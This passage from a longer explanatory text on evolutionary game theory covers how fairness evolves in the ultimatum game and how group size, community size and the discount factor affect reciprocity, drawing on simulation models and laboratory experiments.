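Chance can keep offers well above the minimum even when the same two players never meet again. In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013) simulated a single-round game in populations of 100. Each individual had an offer p and a minimum demand q, both between 0 and 1, and played everyone else in both roles. Strategies spread by a Moran process with fitness e^(wπ), where π is the payoff and w is the intensity of selection. Each newborn had a probability u of being a mutant with a random offer and demand, with u set to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Each run lasted 100 million generations.

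Under strong selection, offers and demands both fell close to zero. Under very weak selection, both averaged about half. Over a range of intermediate selection strengths and a range of mutation rates, average offers were 30 to 50 per cent and average demands 25 to 40 per cent, much as in laboratory experiments.

Part of the explanation is that refusing a low offer hurts the proposer more than the responder. For example, one strategy might offer and demand 40 per cent, and another 20 per cent. When they meet, the stingier player accepts 0.4, leaving the fairer one with 0.6. The fairer player refuses 0.2, so neither earns anything from that offer. Each strategy earns 1 over both roles against its own kind. With these payoffs, the fairer strategy has an invasion barrier of 0.4. In any such pair, the barrier equals the fairer strategy's offer. A fairer strategy that offers less than half is therefore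 risk-dominant, and under weak selection and rare mutation the population spends more time with it than with the stingier one.

A higher offer beats more rivals, but by a smaller margin. If a rival is equally likely to offer and demand any amount from 0 to 1, a strategy that offers and demands x leads it by an average of

2x − 3x²

This is highest when x is one third. Rand and colleagues found that one third is still the most successful offer and demand when the two can differ.

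Frequent mutation changes the calculation because many strategies are present at once. If demands are completely random, a share p of accepters take an offer of p. The offerer then averages p(1 − p), which is highest at one half, while the best demand is zero because every refusal loses money. Under weak selection, when Nu is above 1, the most common strategy is

p = (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu) and q = 1/(2 + Nu)

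With N = 100, the most common offer and demand are both 33 per cent at u = 0.01. The offer rises to 40 per cent at u = 0.03 and 46 per cent at u = 0.1, while the demand falls to 20 and then 8 per cent.

Strong selection protects stingy offerers from this noise by removing the accepters who would refuse them. If a share m of accepters have random demands and the rest accept anything, the best offer is 1 − 1/(2m) when m is above one half, and the minimum otherwise. The best offer is therefore 33 per cent of the prize when m is 0.75 and 17 per cent when m is 0.6. When selection is weak, high demands can stay common because accepters lose little by making them. An accepter who refuses an offer of 10 per cent loses 10 per cent of the prize, while the offerer loses 90 per cent.

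### Selection or biased mutation?

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that most of this fairness comes from the way mutants arise. A mutant's offer and demand are random and average 50 per cent whatever its parent's were, so mutation pushes both back up whenever selection pulls them down. When they let mutants differ from their parents by at most 10 percentage points, average offers and demands fell. At w = 1, both averages stayed below the levels seen in experiments even if every newborn was a mutant.

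Rand and colleagues had also tried small mutations and described the results as qualitatively similar. The two findings are compatible because offers still exceeded demands in Akdeniz and van Veelen's version, although reaching realistic levels took much weaker selection.

Under very weak selection (w = 0.001), with u = 0.001, Akdeniz and van Veelen found that populations were almost uniform at any one time, but their offers and demands drifted over the whole range, nearly independently of each other. The average demand exceeded the average offer almost half the time. This differs from real societies, where offers are related to what accepters will take, so a long-run average that matches the experiments is weak evidence for the model.

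Rand and colleagues also tested their explanation on 140 people recruited online. Participants who found it harder to tell who around them was successful made higher offers and higher demands, as the model predicts for weaker selection. Those who thought first impressions were less accurate made higher offers but not higher demands, as the model predicts for a higher mutation rate. These answers are only indirect measures of selection strength and mutation rate, and the correlations could have other causes.

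*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* raises a further objection to reading the model as one of social learning. People who refuse low offers know that refusing costs them money, so they don't seem to be failing to work out which choice earns more. Akdeniz and van Veelen favour models in which people who are known to refuse low offers get better ones. A repeated game can provide this benefit, because complier offerers make high offers only to accepters who keep demanding them. But Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that repetition explains what people do in single-round experiments.

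### A repeated game with mutants on both sides

Mandal and colleagues included both repetition and chance in their model. Offerers and accepters formed two subpopulations of equal size. Here N is the size of one subpopulation, and it ranged from 2 to 100. Each role had the four strategies described earlier, so there are 16 states in which everyone in the same role uses the same strategy. The high and low shares were again 0.5 and 0.05, δ ranged from 0.03 to 0.99, and w was 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

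Every run started with unfair offerers and unfair accepters. After 100,000 generations, Mandal and colleagues recorded the fairness level, which is the share of rounds in which the offerer makes a high offer and the accepter demands one.

Mandal and colleagues used the rare-mutation method, but let mutants appear in one subpopulation or in both at once. When mutants appear in both, either one, both or neither may take over. They included these double mutations because their definition of an ESS also covers mutants in both roles. At their mutation rate of 0.01, any particular single mutation is 99 times as likely as any particular double mutation.

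Two mutants can help each other if the population is small enough for them to meet often. At δ = 0.9, a complier offerer and a fair accepter who appear together among unfair players both immediately earn more than the residents if N is 9 or less. At δ = 0.3, this happens only if N is 2.

A single mutant is easier to analyse. It plays only against the other subpopulation, which stays uniform, so its payoff advantage Δ over the residents is the same however far it has spread. Its fixation probability is

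ρ = (1 − e^(−wΔ))/(1 − e^(−NwΔ))

Mandal and colleagues estimated the probabilities for double mutants by simulation. They ran 100,000 trials for each case and limited each trial to 10,000 steps, which they judged sufficient. At N = 100, however, a neutral takeover takes 9,900 steps on average, so the limit probably cut off many slow takeovers. The effect on the overall results should be small because double mutations are rare.

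### How fairness changes with N and δ

Mandal and colleagues found that the population size N and the discount factor δ had little effect on fairness at w = 0.1. At w = 0.5 and w = 1, fairness fell as either increased. In large populations, it dropped suddenly near δc, the critical value of about 0.526 above which complier accepters no longer deter unfair offerers.

The formula for ρ helps explain why so little happened at w = 0.1. When payoff differences are small, the effect of selection depends mainly on N times w. Even the largest population (N = 100) was therefore under about the same selection at w = 0.1 as one with N = 10 at w = 1.

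The table compares a step towards fairness with a step away from it at w = 1, both calculated with the formula. In the step towards fairness, a fair accepter replaces unfair accepters who face unfair offerers. In the step away, an unfair offerer replaces complier offerers who face complier accepters.

| Size of each subpopulation (N) | Neutral mutant | Fair accepter takes over, any δ | Unfair offerer takes over, δ = 0.3 | Unfair offerer takes over, δ = 0.9 |
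|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.0046 | 0.000005 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00035 | practically 0 | 0.30 |

The fair accepter gives up only the low share of 0.05 by refusing unfair offers. When N is 10, this loss hardly reduces its chance of taking over. When N is 100, it takes over only about 3 per cent as often as a neutral mutant. If it takes over, unfair offerers earn nothing, and a complier offerer replaces them with a probability of about 0.39. Small populations therefore escape unfairness much more easily than large ones.

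A large population can still lose fairness by neutral drift. Fair offerers can replace complier offerers, and unfair accepters can then replace fair ones, each with probability 1/N. As N grows, the probability of escaping unfairness falls exponentially, faster than 1/N. If N kept growing while w stayed the same, fairness would therefore eventually disappear at every δ.

In small populations, fairness comes mainly from chance. In larger ones, it depends on how well fair pairs, once established, resist unfair mutants, and crossing δc changes that resistance.

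The measure of fairness also depends on δ. If payoffs had no effect, each of the 16 states would be equally common, and offerers and accepters would both choose high in 47 per cent of rounds at δ = 0.3 but only 33 per cent at δ = 0.9. Anti-compliers cause this difference because they open high but soon move away from an equal split, and the first round counts for more in a short game. Some of the decline in fairness with δ would therefore occur without selection.

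### Which strategies hold the population?

Mandal and colleagues compared δ = 0.3 with δ = 0.9 at N = 50 and w = 1. At δ = 0.3, two fair pairs were most common, with complier offerers matched with either complier or fair accepters. At δ = 0.9, the pair with complier accepters almost disappeared, and most of the remaining fairness came from the pair with fair accepters. Unfair pairs became more common, including unfair offerers with complier accepters.

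Complier offerers with fair accepters can still lose their protection against unfair offerers by drift. At either δ, a complier accepter replaces the fair accepters with a probability of 0.02. An unfair offerer then takes over with a probability of only about 5 in a million at δ = 0.3, but 0.30 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.9, a new fair accepter restores the previous pair with a probability of only 0.02.

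Complier accepters can persist for a long time after unfair offerers have taken over. They lose the low share of 0.05 by refusing it in the first round, but that round has a weight of only 0.1 at δ = 0.9, so an unfair accepter earns 0.005 more per round. An unfair accepter therefore replaces them with a probability of 0.023, barely above the 0.02 for a neutral mutant.

In the repeated donation game, by contrast, a larger population and a longer game both helped TFT over much of the range.

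### When refusing restores the resource

Patra and colleagues found a similar effect of population size in their model of a renewable resource. The model had 16 strategies in each role, giving 256 uniform states, and a selection strength of 0.5. When the resource recovered slowly, fairness hardly varied with δ in small populations but varied substantially in large ones. They attribute this to drift, which outweighs payoff differences in small populations. Accepters in this model respond to the current offer, so the pattern doesn't depend on simultaneous moves.

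When the resource recovers slowly, both players can gain from the refusals that restore it. Suppose that a depleted resource yields a fraction d of the normal prize, and that the game starts with the resource depleted. Two players who split every prize equally keep it depleted and average d/2 each. If they instead fail to agree whenever it is depleted, they share a full prize every second round and average

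δ/(2(1 + δ))

Letting the resource recover is better when d is below δ/(1 + δ), which is 33 per cent at δ = 0.5 and 47 per cent at δ = 0.9, so players have more reason to do it in longer games. However, a pair that does so can split equally in at most half of all rounds. A low fairness level in this model may therefore reflect missed agreements rather than unequal shares.

### Mistakes, local interaction and more frequent mutation

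The sudden drop near δc depends on the small set of strategies in Mandal and colleagues' study. Adding accepters who refuse several low offers before giving in could move the drop to longer games or make it more gradual.

Players in the model also never make mistakes. If two compliers have just split equally and the offerer then chooses low by accident, the accepter refuses, and the pair alternates between equal splits and refusals until another mistake occurs. A fair accepter doesn't copy the low offer, so a complier offerer and a fair accepter return to an equal split in the next round. Mistakes would therefore favour fair accepters over complier accepters and make it harder for complier accepters to drift in.

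Mistakes by accepters would have a less helpful effect. If a fair accepter accidentally demands low, a complier offerer makes a low offer in the next round, and the accepter refuses it. A fair offerer keeps offering half, so it earns slightly more than the complier. Fair offerers could then replace complier offerers more easily, which would remove the penalty for low demands. Without a simulation, it isn't clear whether mistakes would make fairness more or less common overall.

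Interaction with neighbours may also help fairness persist under stronger selection. In *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*, Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015) placed separate species of offerers and accepters on a grid. Weaker selection generally favoured fairness, whether individuals interacted locally or with the whole population. Under stronger selection, local interaction led to fairer strategies. A large population with local interaction may therefore stay fairer than the well-mixed model predicts.

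Mandal and colleagues use a mutation rate of 0.01 but assume the rare-mutation limit, in which each new mutant strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears. They report that lower rates only slow the approach to the long-run result. But if 0.01 meant that 1 per cent of all births produced mutants, about 99 new mutants would arrive during an average neutral takeover in a subpopulation of 100. Many strategies would then be present at once, and Rand and colleagues found higher offers but lower demands under those conditions. In the repeated game, lower demands could weaken fairness, because complier offerers offer half only to accepters who insist on it.

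## Does cooperation need a higher discount factor when more players are involved?

"More players" can mean three things. The group size, g, is the number of players in a single game. The community size, M, is the number of people from whom each round's partners come. The population size, N, is the number of individuals among whom strategies spread. If twelve colleagues form new teams of three every week and pick up working habits from anyone in a city of 10,000, then g is 3, M is 12 and N is 10,000. If two partners stay together for the whole game, g and M are both 2.

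Community size and group size affect the required δ differently. If partners change every round, a larger community needs a higher δ. A larger group that stays together can keep cooperating at about the same δ as a pair, but usually needs a higher δ to start cooperating. In a community of fixed size, forming larger groups can even lower the required δ.

### Groups that stay together

Suppose each of g players decides in every round whether to pay a cost c to give the other g − 1 players a total benefit b, split equally among them. With two players, this is the donation game. If everyone cooperates, each player earns b − c per round, regardless of group size.

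Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1988), in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups*, studied reciprocators who cooperate in the first round and continue only if enough of the others cooperated in the previous round. A strict reciprocator continues only if all of the others did. In a group of three or more strict reciprocators, one defection ends cooperation for good, because the other members defect in response and then keep responding to one another's defections.

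A player who defects in such a group saves c once and loses b − c in every later round, just as against tit-for-tat (TFT) in a pair. The minimum δ is therefore c/b for any group size. If contributors also receive an equal share of their own contribution, as in the usual public goods game, contributing reduces their own payoff by only c − b/g. For b = 3 and c = 1, the minimum δ is then 0.17 in a group of 5 and 0.26 in a group of 10, and it approaches one third as the group grows.

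Starting cooperation is much harder. Strict reciprocators benefit from later rounds only if everyone in the group is one. When their share of a very large population is x and groups form at random, the chance that all the others in the group are reciprocators is x^(g−1). At a share of 10 per cent, this is one in ten for a pair but one in 10,000 for a group of 5. Strict reciprocators do better than players who always defect (AllD) only if x is above

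x* = [c(1 − δ)/((b − c)δ)]^(1/(g−1))

For b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, this invasion barrier is 5.6 per cent in pairs, 24 per cent in groups of 3, 49 per cent in groups of 5 and 73 per cent in groups of 10. A longer game lowers the barrier, but a group of 5 would need more than 52,000 expected rounds to match the barrier of a pair with 10. Boyd and Richerson concluded that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

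### Can reciprocators afford to be tolerant?

Reciprocators who tolerate some defection can start from a smaller share of the population, because they don't need a group made up entirely of reciprocators. But a lone defector among them keeps receiving benefits without contributing, so tolerant reciprocators can't eliminate AllD, and the two coexist.

A tolerant reciprocator gains an advantage over AllD only when its own contribution makes the difference between continued cooperation and collapse. If too few others reciprocate, cooperation stops anyway, and if more than enough do, AllD enjoys the same benefits for free. The table shows the outcome in groups of 5 with b = 3 and c = 1:

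| Number of the other four who must cooperate | Share needed to spread, δ = 0.9 | Final share, δ = 0.9 | Share needed to spread, δ = 0.99 | Final share, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49% | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 80% | 13% | 83% |
| 2 | Never ahead | None | 6.5% | 38% |

Reciprocators who require only two others to cooperate cannot outperform defectors at any share of the population unless the game is expected to last more than 19 rounds. In longer games, they can spread from a smaller initial share than other reciprocators can, but most of the population continues to defect.

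Tolerance also helps when reciprocators cluster together. Suppose a few reciprocators live among defectors in groups of five, and each of the other four members of a reciprocator's group is also a reciprocator with probability p. At δ = 0.9, reciprocators spread if p is above 15 per cent when they require two of the others to cooperate, 21 per cent when they require three and 29 per cent when they require all four. Strict reciprocators in groups of 10 need about 33 per cent, almost the same as unconditional cooperators need in a single round. Repetition hardly helps them because they are almost never in a fully cooperative group.

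*A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (2016) reports the same ordering for relatedness. Modest relatedness is enough for strategies that require a small fraction of the group to cooperate, while those that require near-universal cooperation need high relatedness. *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* finds that longer games also help, since the relatedness that such reciprocators need falls as the average game length rises from 1 to 1,000 rounds.

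Mistakes are another reason for tolerance. If each player defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, a group of g strict reciprocators gets through a round without a mistake with probability 0.99^g. At δ = 0.9, the expected number of rounds that begin with cooperation intact falls from 10 without mistakes to 7.9 in a group of 3 and 5.4 in a group of 10. A larger group therefore needs a higher δ to preserve the same amount of cooperation.

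With more memory, a group can recover from mistakes without letting anyone exploit it. Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, constructed a strategy designed to reach full cooperation without ever letting another player do better than its user. In a group of g players, it uses the previous 2g − 1 rounds, which is 3 for a pair and 19 for a group of 10. As in pairs, no strategy can guarantee both properties when the game may end.

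### A single reciprocator in a finite population

Shun Kurokawa and Yasuo Ihara (2009), in *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, asked when selection favours the takeover of a finite population of defectors by a single reciprocator. They generalized the one-third law, which gives the highest invasion barrier at which this happens in pairs under weak selection and in a large population. For groups of size g, the limit is

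x* < {2/[g(g + 1)]}^(1/(g−1))

The calculation for strict reciprocators weights the stages of a takeover in the same way as in pairs. With these weights, the average chance that all the other members of a group are reciprocators is 2/[g(g + 1)], which is one third in a pair and one fifteenth in a group of 5. Selection favours the takeover if this chance, multiplied by the gains from later rounds, exceeds the first-round cost:

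(b − c)δ/(1 − δ) × 2/[g(g + 1)] > c

The limit on the barrier rises with g, but the barrier usually rises too. Columns two to five of the table use b = 3 and c = 1. In the last column, each of the other members receives 1.5 from every contribution, so the total benefit grows with the group.

| Group size (g) | Highest barrier at which selection favours takeover | Barrier at δ = 0.9 | Minimum expected rounds | Minimum δ | Minimum expected rounds if each other member receives 1.5 |
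|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.056 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 4 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 8.5 | 0.88 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 28.5 | 0.96 | 5.4 |

Larger groups need longer games for cooperation when the total benefit is fixed. If each member's benefit is fixed instead, the same contribution helps more people in a larger group, and groups of 3 to 10 all need shorter games than pairs. In still larger groups, the minimum length eventually grows roughly in proportion to group size g, because fully cooperative groups become rare faster than the benefits increase.

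This finding is compatible with Boyd and Richerson's. In the last column's example at δ = 0.9, the barrier rises from 22 per cent in pairs to 39 per cent in groups of 5, so reciprocators in an infinite population need a larger initial share to spread. But once they pass the barrier, they gain much more in the larger groups. Their average advantage over the whole takeover, with the weights above, is four times as large in groups of 5 as in pairs. Under weak selection, chance can carry a few mutants past the barrier, so these later gains affect how likely reciprocators are to take over.

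Stronger selection makes the barrier matter more. Reciprocators in groups of 5 stay behind for longer, and their disadvantage shrinks only slightly until they are close to the barrier. Their total disadvantage across all shares below the barrier is nearly three times as large as in pairs. In a sufficiently large population with a fixed selection strength, a single reciprocator is therefore less likely to succeed in groups of 5 than in pairs.

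The best level of tolerance depends on the benefit of cooperation, b. *Evolution of groupwise cooperation* describes a trade-off in which less generous reciprocators withdraw from defectors sooner, while more generous ones are better at maintaining cooperation when defectors are rare. In groups of 5 with b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours strict reciprocators taking over if the game is expected to last more than 8.5 rounds. Tolerant reciprocators, who require only three of the other four players to cooperate, need more than 11. If b is 6, the tolerant reciprocators need only 3.5 rounds and the strict ones need 4.

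### When partners change every round

TFT works only if players meet the same partner again. Suppose instead that members of a community form new pairs at random each round and can't recognize one another. A defector may never meet its victim again, so the victim can't retaliate directly.

Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that such a community can sustain cooperation even if people know only what has happened to them. Each person cooperates until someone defects against them, and from then on defects against everyone. One defection therefore spreads through the whole community and eventually back to whoever defected first, a process economists call contagious punishment.

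Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, express the first defector's payoff through a contact rate, which is the average chance per round of meeting someone who still cooperates. In the donation game, a defector gets b from each cooperator and nothing from other defectors. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

contact rate × b ≤ b − c

In a fixed pair, the defector meets a cooperator only in the first round, so the contact rate is 1 − δ and the condition for cooperation is again δ ≥ c/b.

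With four people, the spread of defection takes longer:

1. In the first round, the defector meets a cooperator for certain and gets b. The victim then becomes a defector too, which leaves two defectors and two cooperators.
2. If there is another round, the two defectors meet each other with a probability of one third. They earn nothing, and nobody new starts defecting.
3. Otherwise, each defector meets a cooperator and gets b, and from then on everybody defects.

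Let E be the number of cooperators that the first defector can expect to meet from the second round on, once that round has begun. Since step 2 can repeat,

E = 2/3 + (1/3)δE, which means E = 2/(3 − δ)

The contact rate is therefore (1 − δ)[1 + 2δ/(3 − δ)]. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn 2 per round, while the defector averages 2.1 at δ = 0.5 and 1.8 at δ = 0.6. Cooperation requires a δ of at least about 0.54, compared with one third in a fixed pair.

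In larger communities, the defector can expect to exploit more people before the punishment reaches it. Later rounds must then carry more weight for the punishment to outweigh these gains. These are the minimum values for b = 3 and c = 1, with an approximation for the largest community:

| Community size (M) | Minimum δ | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 2.6 |
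| 12 | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | About 0.89 | About 9 |

The minimum discount factor (δ) rises slowly with community size because the number of defectors can double in each round, so doubling the size of a large community delays the punishment by only about one round. A smaller temptation to defect lowers the minimum but doesn't remove the effect of size. Camera and Gioffré give an example in which defecting against a cooperator gains only a tenth of the surplus from mutual cooperation. A community of 20 then needs a δ of 0.48, while a fixed pair would need only 0.09.

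### When δ is too high for punishment

Contagious punishment also works only if victims are willing to carry it out. Someone who has just met a defector might prefer to cooperate in the next round, because this could keep another person from defecting and leave more cooperators to exploit later.

In the community of four, cooperating in this way lowers the victim's payoff by c whoever the partner is, but it slows the spread of defection only if the partner is still a cooperator, which has a probability of two thirds. In that case, the other defector converts the other cooperator in the same round. Only the partner is then still a cooperator, and the victim has a one in three chance of meeting them again in the next round. The expected gain is therefore 2δb/9. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 2δ/3, which is always less than c, so the victim does better to defect.

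But in a larger community, slowing the spread of defection can be worthwhile when δ is high. Calculations by Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, imply that the gain from doing so in a community of 12 is 29 per cent of b at δ = 0.9 and 36 per cent at δ = 0.99. If c is a third of b, victims punish at δ = 0.9 but not at 0.99, where the gain exceeds c. The contagious strategy is then an equilibrium only when δ is between about 0.70 and 0.95.

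Punishing remains worthwhile at every δ if a player loses enough by cooperating with a defector. Camera and Gioffré show that, in a community of M players, a loss of at least M − 2 times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is enough. In the donation game, a community of 12 meets this condition only if b is no more than 1.1 times c.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found that cooperation is possible without excessive patience and withstands small amounts of noise. One way to achieve this is to use a public random signal to end the punishment and return the whole community to cooperation. If the punishment continues after each round with probability q, Camera and Gioffré's conditions depend on qδ instead of δ. In the community of 12, a 10 per cent chance of ending the punishment after each round (q = 0.9) reduces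 δ = 0.99 to an effective 0.891, at which victims are willing to punish.

Forgiveness also reduces the penalty for the first defection, so the minimum δ rises from 0.70 to 0.78 in this example. Letting people see what happens in other pairs lowers the minimum δ, because defection then spreads faster. If everyone sees every move, punishment starts in the next round, and the minimum δ is c/b in a community of any size.

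### Larger groups in the same community

Forming larger groups also speeds up punishment, because one defection reaches more people at once. Duffy and Xie calculated this for a community of 12 that forms new groups at random every round. As in the earlier examples, full cooperation is worth the same in every group size. At δ = 0.7, the contagious strategy is an equilibrium if c/b lies between the two values in each row:

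| Group size (g) | Lowest c/b at which victims punish | Highest c/b at which nobody defects first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.70 |

If b is 3 and c is 1, cooperation narrowly fails in pairs, where the unrounded limit is 0.331, but is possible in all larger groups. When g is 12, the whole community plays together in every round, and the condition is again δ ≥ c/b.

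Group size and community size therefore have opposite effects here. In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) kept groups at two players and checked communities of 2 to 30 people at δ = 0.9. With c = b/2, the contagious strategy was an equilibrium in every community.

### Could contagious punishment evolve?

These results show that nobody gains by abandoning the contagious strategy once everyone else uses it, but not that a population would come to use it. AllD is also an equilibrium at every δ, as it is in fixed pairs.

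Suppose communities of four form at random from a very large population, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. In a community without defectors, a contagious player averages 2 per round, while an AllD player in its place would average only 0.56. But if at least one of the other three is a defector, the contagious player averages 0.1 less per round than AllD would. Contagious players therefore spread only if they make up more than 40 per cent of the population, compared with 5.6 per cent for TFT in fixed pairs.

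As with TFT, unconditional cooperators can drift into an established population of contagious players. They don't pass on the punishment, which gives later defectors more time to exploit the community.

Under a related rule called generalized reciprocity, individuals help the next person they meet if the last one helped them. In evolutionary models of well-mixed populations, this rule evolves less easily than forms of reciprocity that use more information. In 2005, Thomas Pfeiffer and colleagues found that it could evolve in small groups, and Ian Hamilton and Michael Taborsky found that it could evolve if individuals sometimes left their group.

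## Do people respond to the discount factor and to group size as the models predict?

In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more with a regular partner when another round is more likely, especially after they have played several games. Cooperation varies with the size of the invasion barrier and can stay rare even where it is an equilibrium. People who change partners every round usually cooperate much less.

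Participants change their behaviour within a session of an hour or two in response to their earlier games. The experiments are therefore relevant to models in which strategies spread by learning rather than reproduction. They are too short to show which strategies would prevail over thousands of generations.

### How a laboratory creates δ

In experiments, a random draw after each round decides whether the game continues. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had a participant roll a four-sided die in front of everyone. Duffy and Ochs had a computer draw a number from 1 to 100 and continued the game if it was 90 or less, so δ was 0.9. When a game ends, participants usually get new partners and start again, so each plays many repeated games in one session. Because the rounds follow one another quickly,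 impatience hardly matters, and δ is the chance of another round.

Participants know that the session can't last forever, so they might not believe that δ is constant. But they seem to understand roughly how long the games last. In their survey of this research, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) report that participants guessed an average of 1.96 rounds when the correct answer was 2, and 3.81 when it was 4.

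Experimenters can also create δ by shrinking the payoffs from round to round, and participants' response to δ depends partly on the method used. Fréchette and Yuksel compared several methods. With each, participants cooperated more when mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, but the difference was largest with purely random endings. At the same discount rate, participants defected more if they expected to play more rounds.

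### Uncertain endings and fixed lengths

A higher δ also means more rounds, and people might cooperate more in longer games even if they know when the game will end. To separate the two effects, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed, known length. The 390 participants were students at the University of California, Los Angeles. No two met in more than one game, and the pairing prevented anyone's choices from affecting how their later partners behaved.

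The table shows how many participants cooperated, leaving out the first three games of each kind, when they were still learning.

| Rounds (expected or fixed) | First round, random ending | First round, fixed length | Last round, fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | – |
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 7% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% | 11% |

Over all rounds, cooperation in games with random endings rose from 9 per cent at δ = 0 to 27 per cent at δ = 0.5 and 38 per cent at δ = 0.75. Uncertainty about the ending itself increased cooperation, because participants cooperated more in the first round of these games than in the first round of fixed-length games with the same expected length. However, a third of participants still cooperated in the first round of the four-round games, where nobody would have cooperated if they had all reasoned back from the known last round.

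Not every experiment finds this difference. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey mentions a public goods experiment in which contributions were no higher with random endings than with fixed ones, although they fell more between the first and last rounds when the length was fixed.

Dal Bó also tested whether people respond to the exact threshold for δ. In one version of the game, T was 100, R 65, P 35 and S 10. In the other, R rose to 75 and P to 45. Steady cooperation is an equilibrium only if δ is at least 0.54 in the first version and 0.45 in the second. At δ = 0.5, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds in the first version and 19 per cent in the second. Cooperation showed no such increase in single-round games, so the payoffs alone don't explain the difference.

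Even 19 per cent is far from full cooperation, possibly because the invasion barrier of TFT against AllD is high. In the second version at δ = 0.5, it is 88 per cent, so cooperating is worthwhile only for someone who expects almost everyone else to reciprocate.

### Experience and the invasion barrier

Participants in the earliest experiments responded only weakly to δ. Roth and Murnighan reported first-round cooperation of 19 per cent at δ = 0.105, 30 per cent at 0.5 and 36 per cent at 0.895. In their second study, published in 1983, cooperation was lower at the highest δ than at 0.5. Participants in both studies faced a preprogrammed opponent and played only one game at each δ, so they had little chance to learn.

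The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette pools the data of 2,415 people from 15 later studies with 32 combinations of δ and payoffs. From these data, they estimate first-round cooperation for Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, which are equivalent to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1:

| δ | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
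| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by about 14 percentage points in the first game and 61 points in the fifteenth. Inexperienced participants cooperate fairly often whatever δ is. With practice, they learn to defect in short games and cooperate in long ones.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) followed this learning more closely. They recruited 266 students at New York University and assigned each to one of six combinations of δ and the reward R, with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games. The table lists the combinations from the highest barrier to the lowest, with the share of students who cooperated in the first round.

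| δ | Reward (R) | Invasion barrier | Cooperation in the first game | Cooperation across all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | No share is enough | 34% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Steady cooperation is an equilibrium in every row except the first, but participants often failed to reach it. First-round cooperation fell from 31 per cent early in the sessions to 22 per cent after more than 110 rounds when the barrier was above one half, and rose from 47 to 71 per cent when it was below. Even with the lower barrier, cooperation ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions. Only the combination in the last row led to high cooperation in every session.

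If we assume that everyone who cooperates in the first round plays TFT and everyone else plays AllD, the replicator equation correctly predicts the direction of change for five of the six combinations. The exception is δ = 0.5 with R = 48, where 57 per cent cooperated at first, well above the barrier of 38 per cent, but cooperation averaged only 39 per cent over all games.

Weak incentives don't explain the exception. At the initial shares, TFT would have earned about 4 cents more per game than AllD in this case, compared with about 3 cents more at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where cooperation rose. Chance may have played a part, since each combination was tested in only three sessions of 12 to 20 people.

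The pooled data confirm that the barrier matters and show why the equilibrium threshold predicts cooperation poorly. Unlike the threshold, the barrier depends on S, the payoff of a cooperator whose partner defects. In one treatment with δ = 0.75, the loss from being exploited was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation. Although δ was above the threshold of 0.5, the barrier was 80 per cent, and few participants cooperated. In another treatment, with δ = 0.875 and a much smaller loss from being exploited, the barrier was 5 per cent, and most participants cooperated.

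By the fifteenth game, cooperation was roughly 11 percentage points higher when the barrier was 10 points lower, if the barrier was below one half. Above one half, its size made no clear difference. The distance between δ and the value at which TFT becomes risk-dominant predicts cooperation about as well. The two measures are so closely related in the available experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell which predicts cooperation better.

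These experiments don't test the one-third law, because the law concerns a single reciprocator among defectors, and in the experiment at New York University at least a third of the participants cooperated from the start. The experiments also don't test whether reciprocity spreads best in medium-sized populations, which would require sessions of very different sizes with the same δ and payoffs.

### How participants learn, and what they play

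In many evolutionary models, individuals copy others who earn more. Participants in these experiments usually see only their own payoffs and their current partner's choices, so they learn from personal experience. According to the survey, people were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of a game if their previous partner had done so. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after one of 5 rounds at the same δ. A chance run of long games can therefore increase cooperation.

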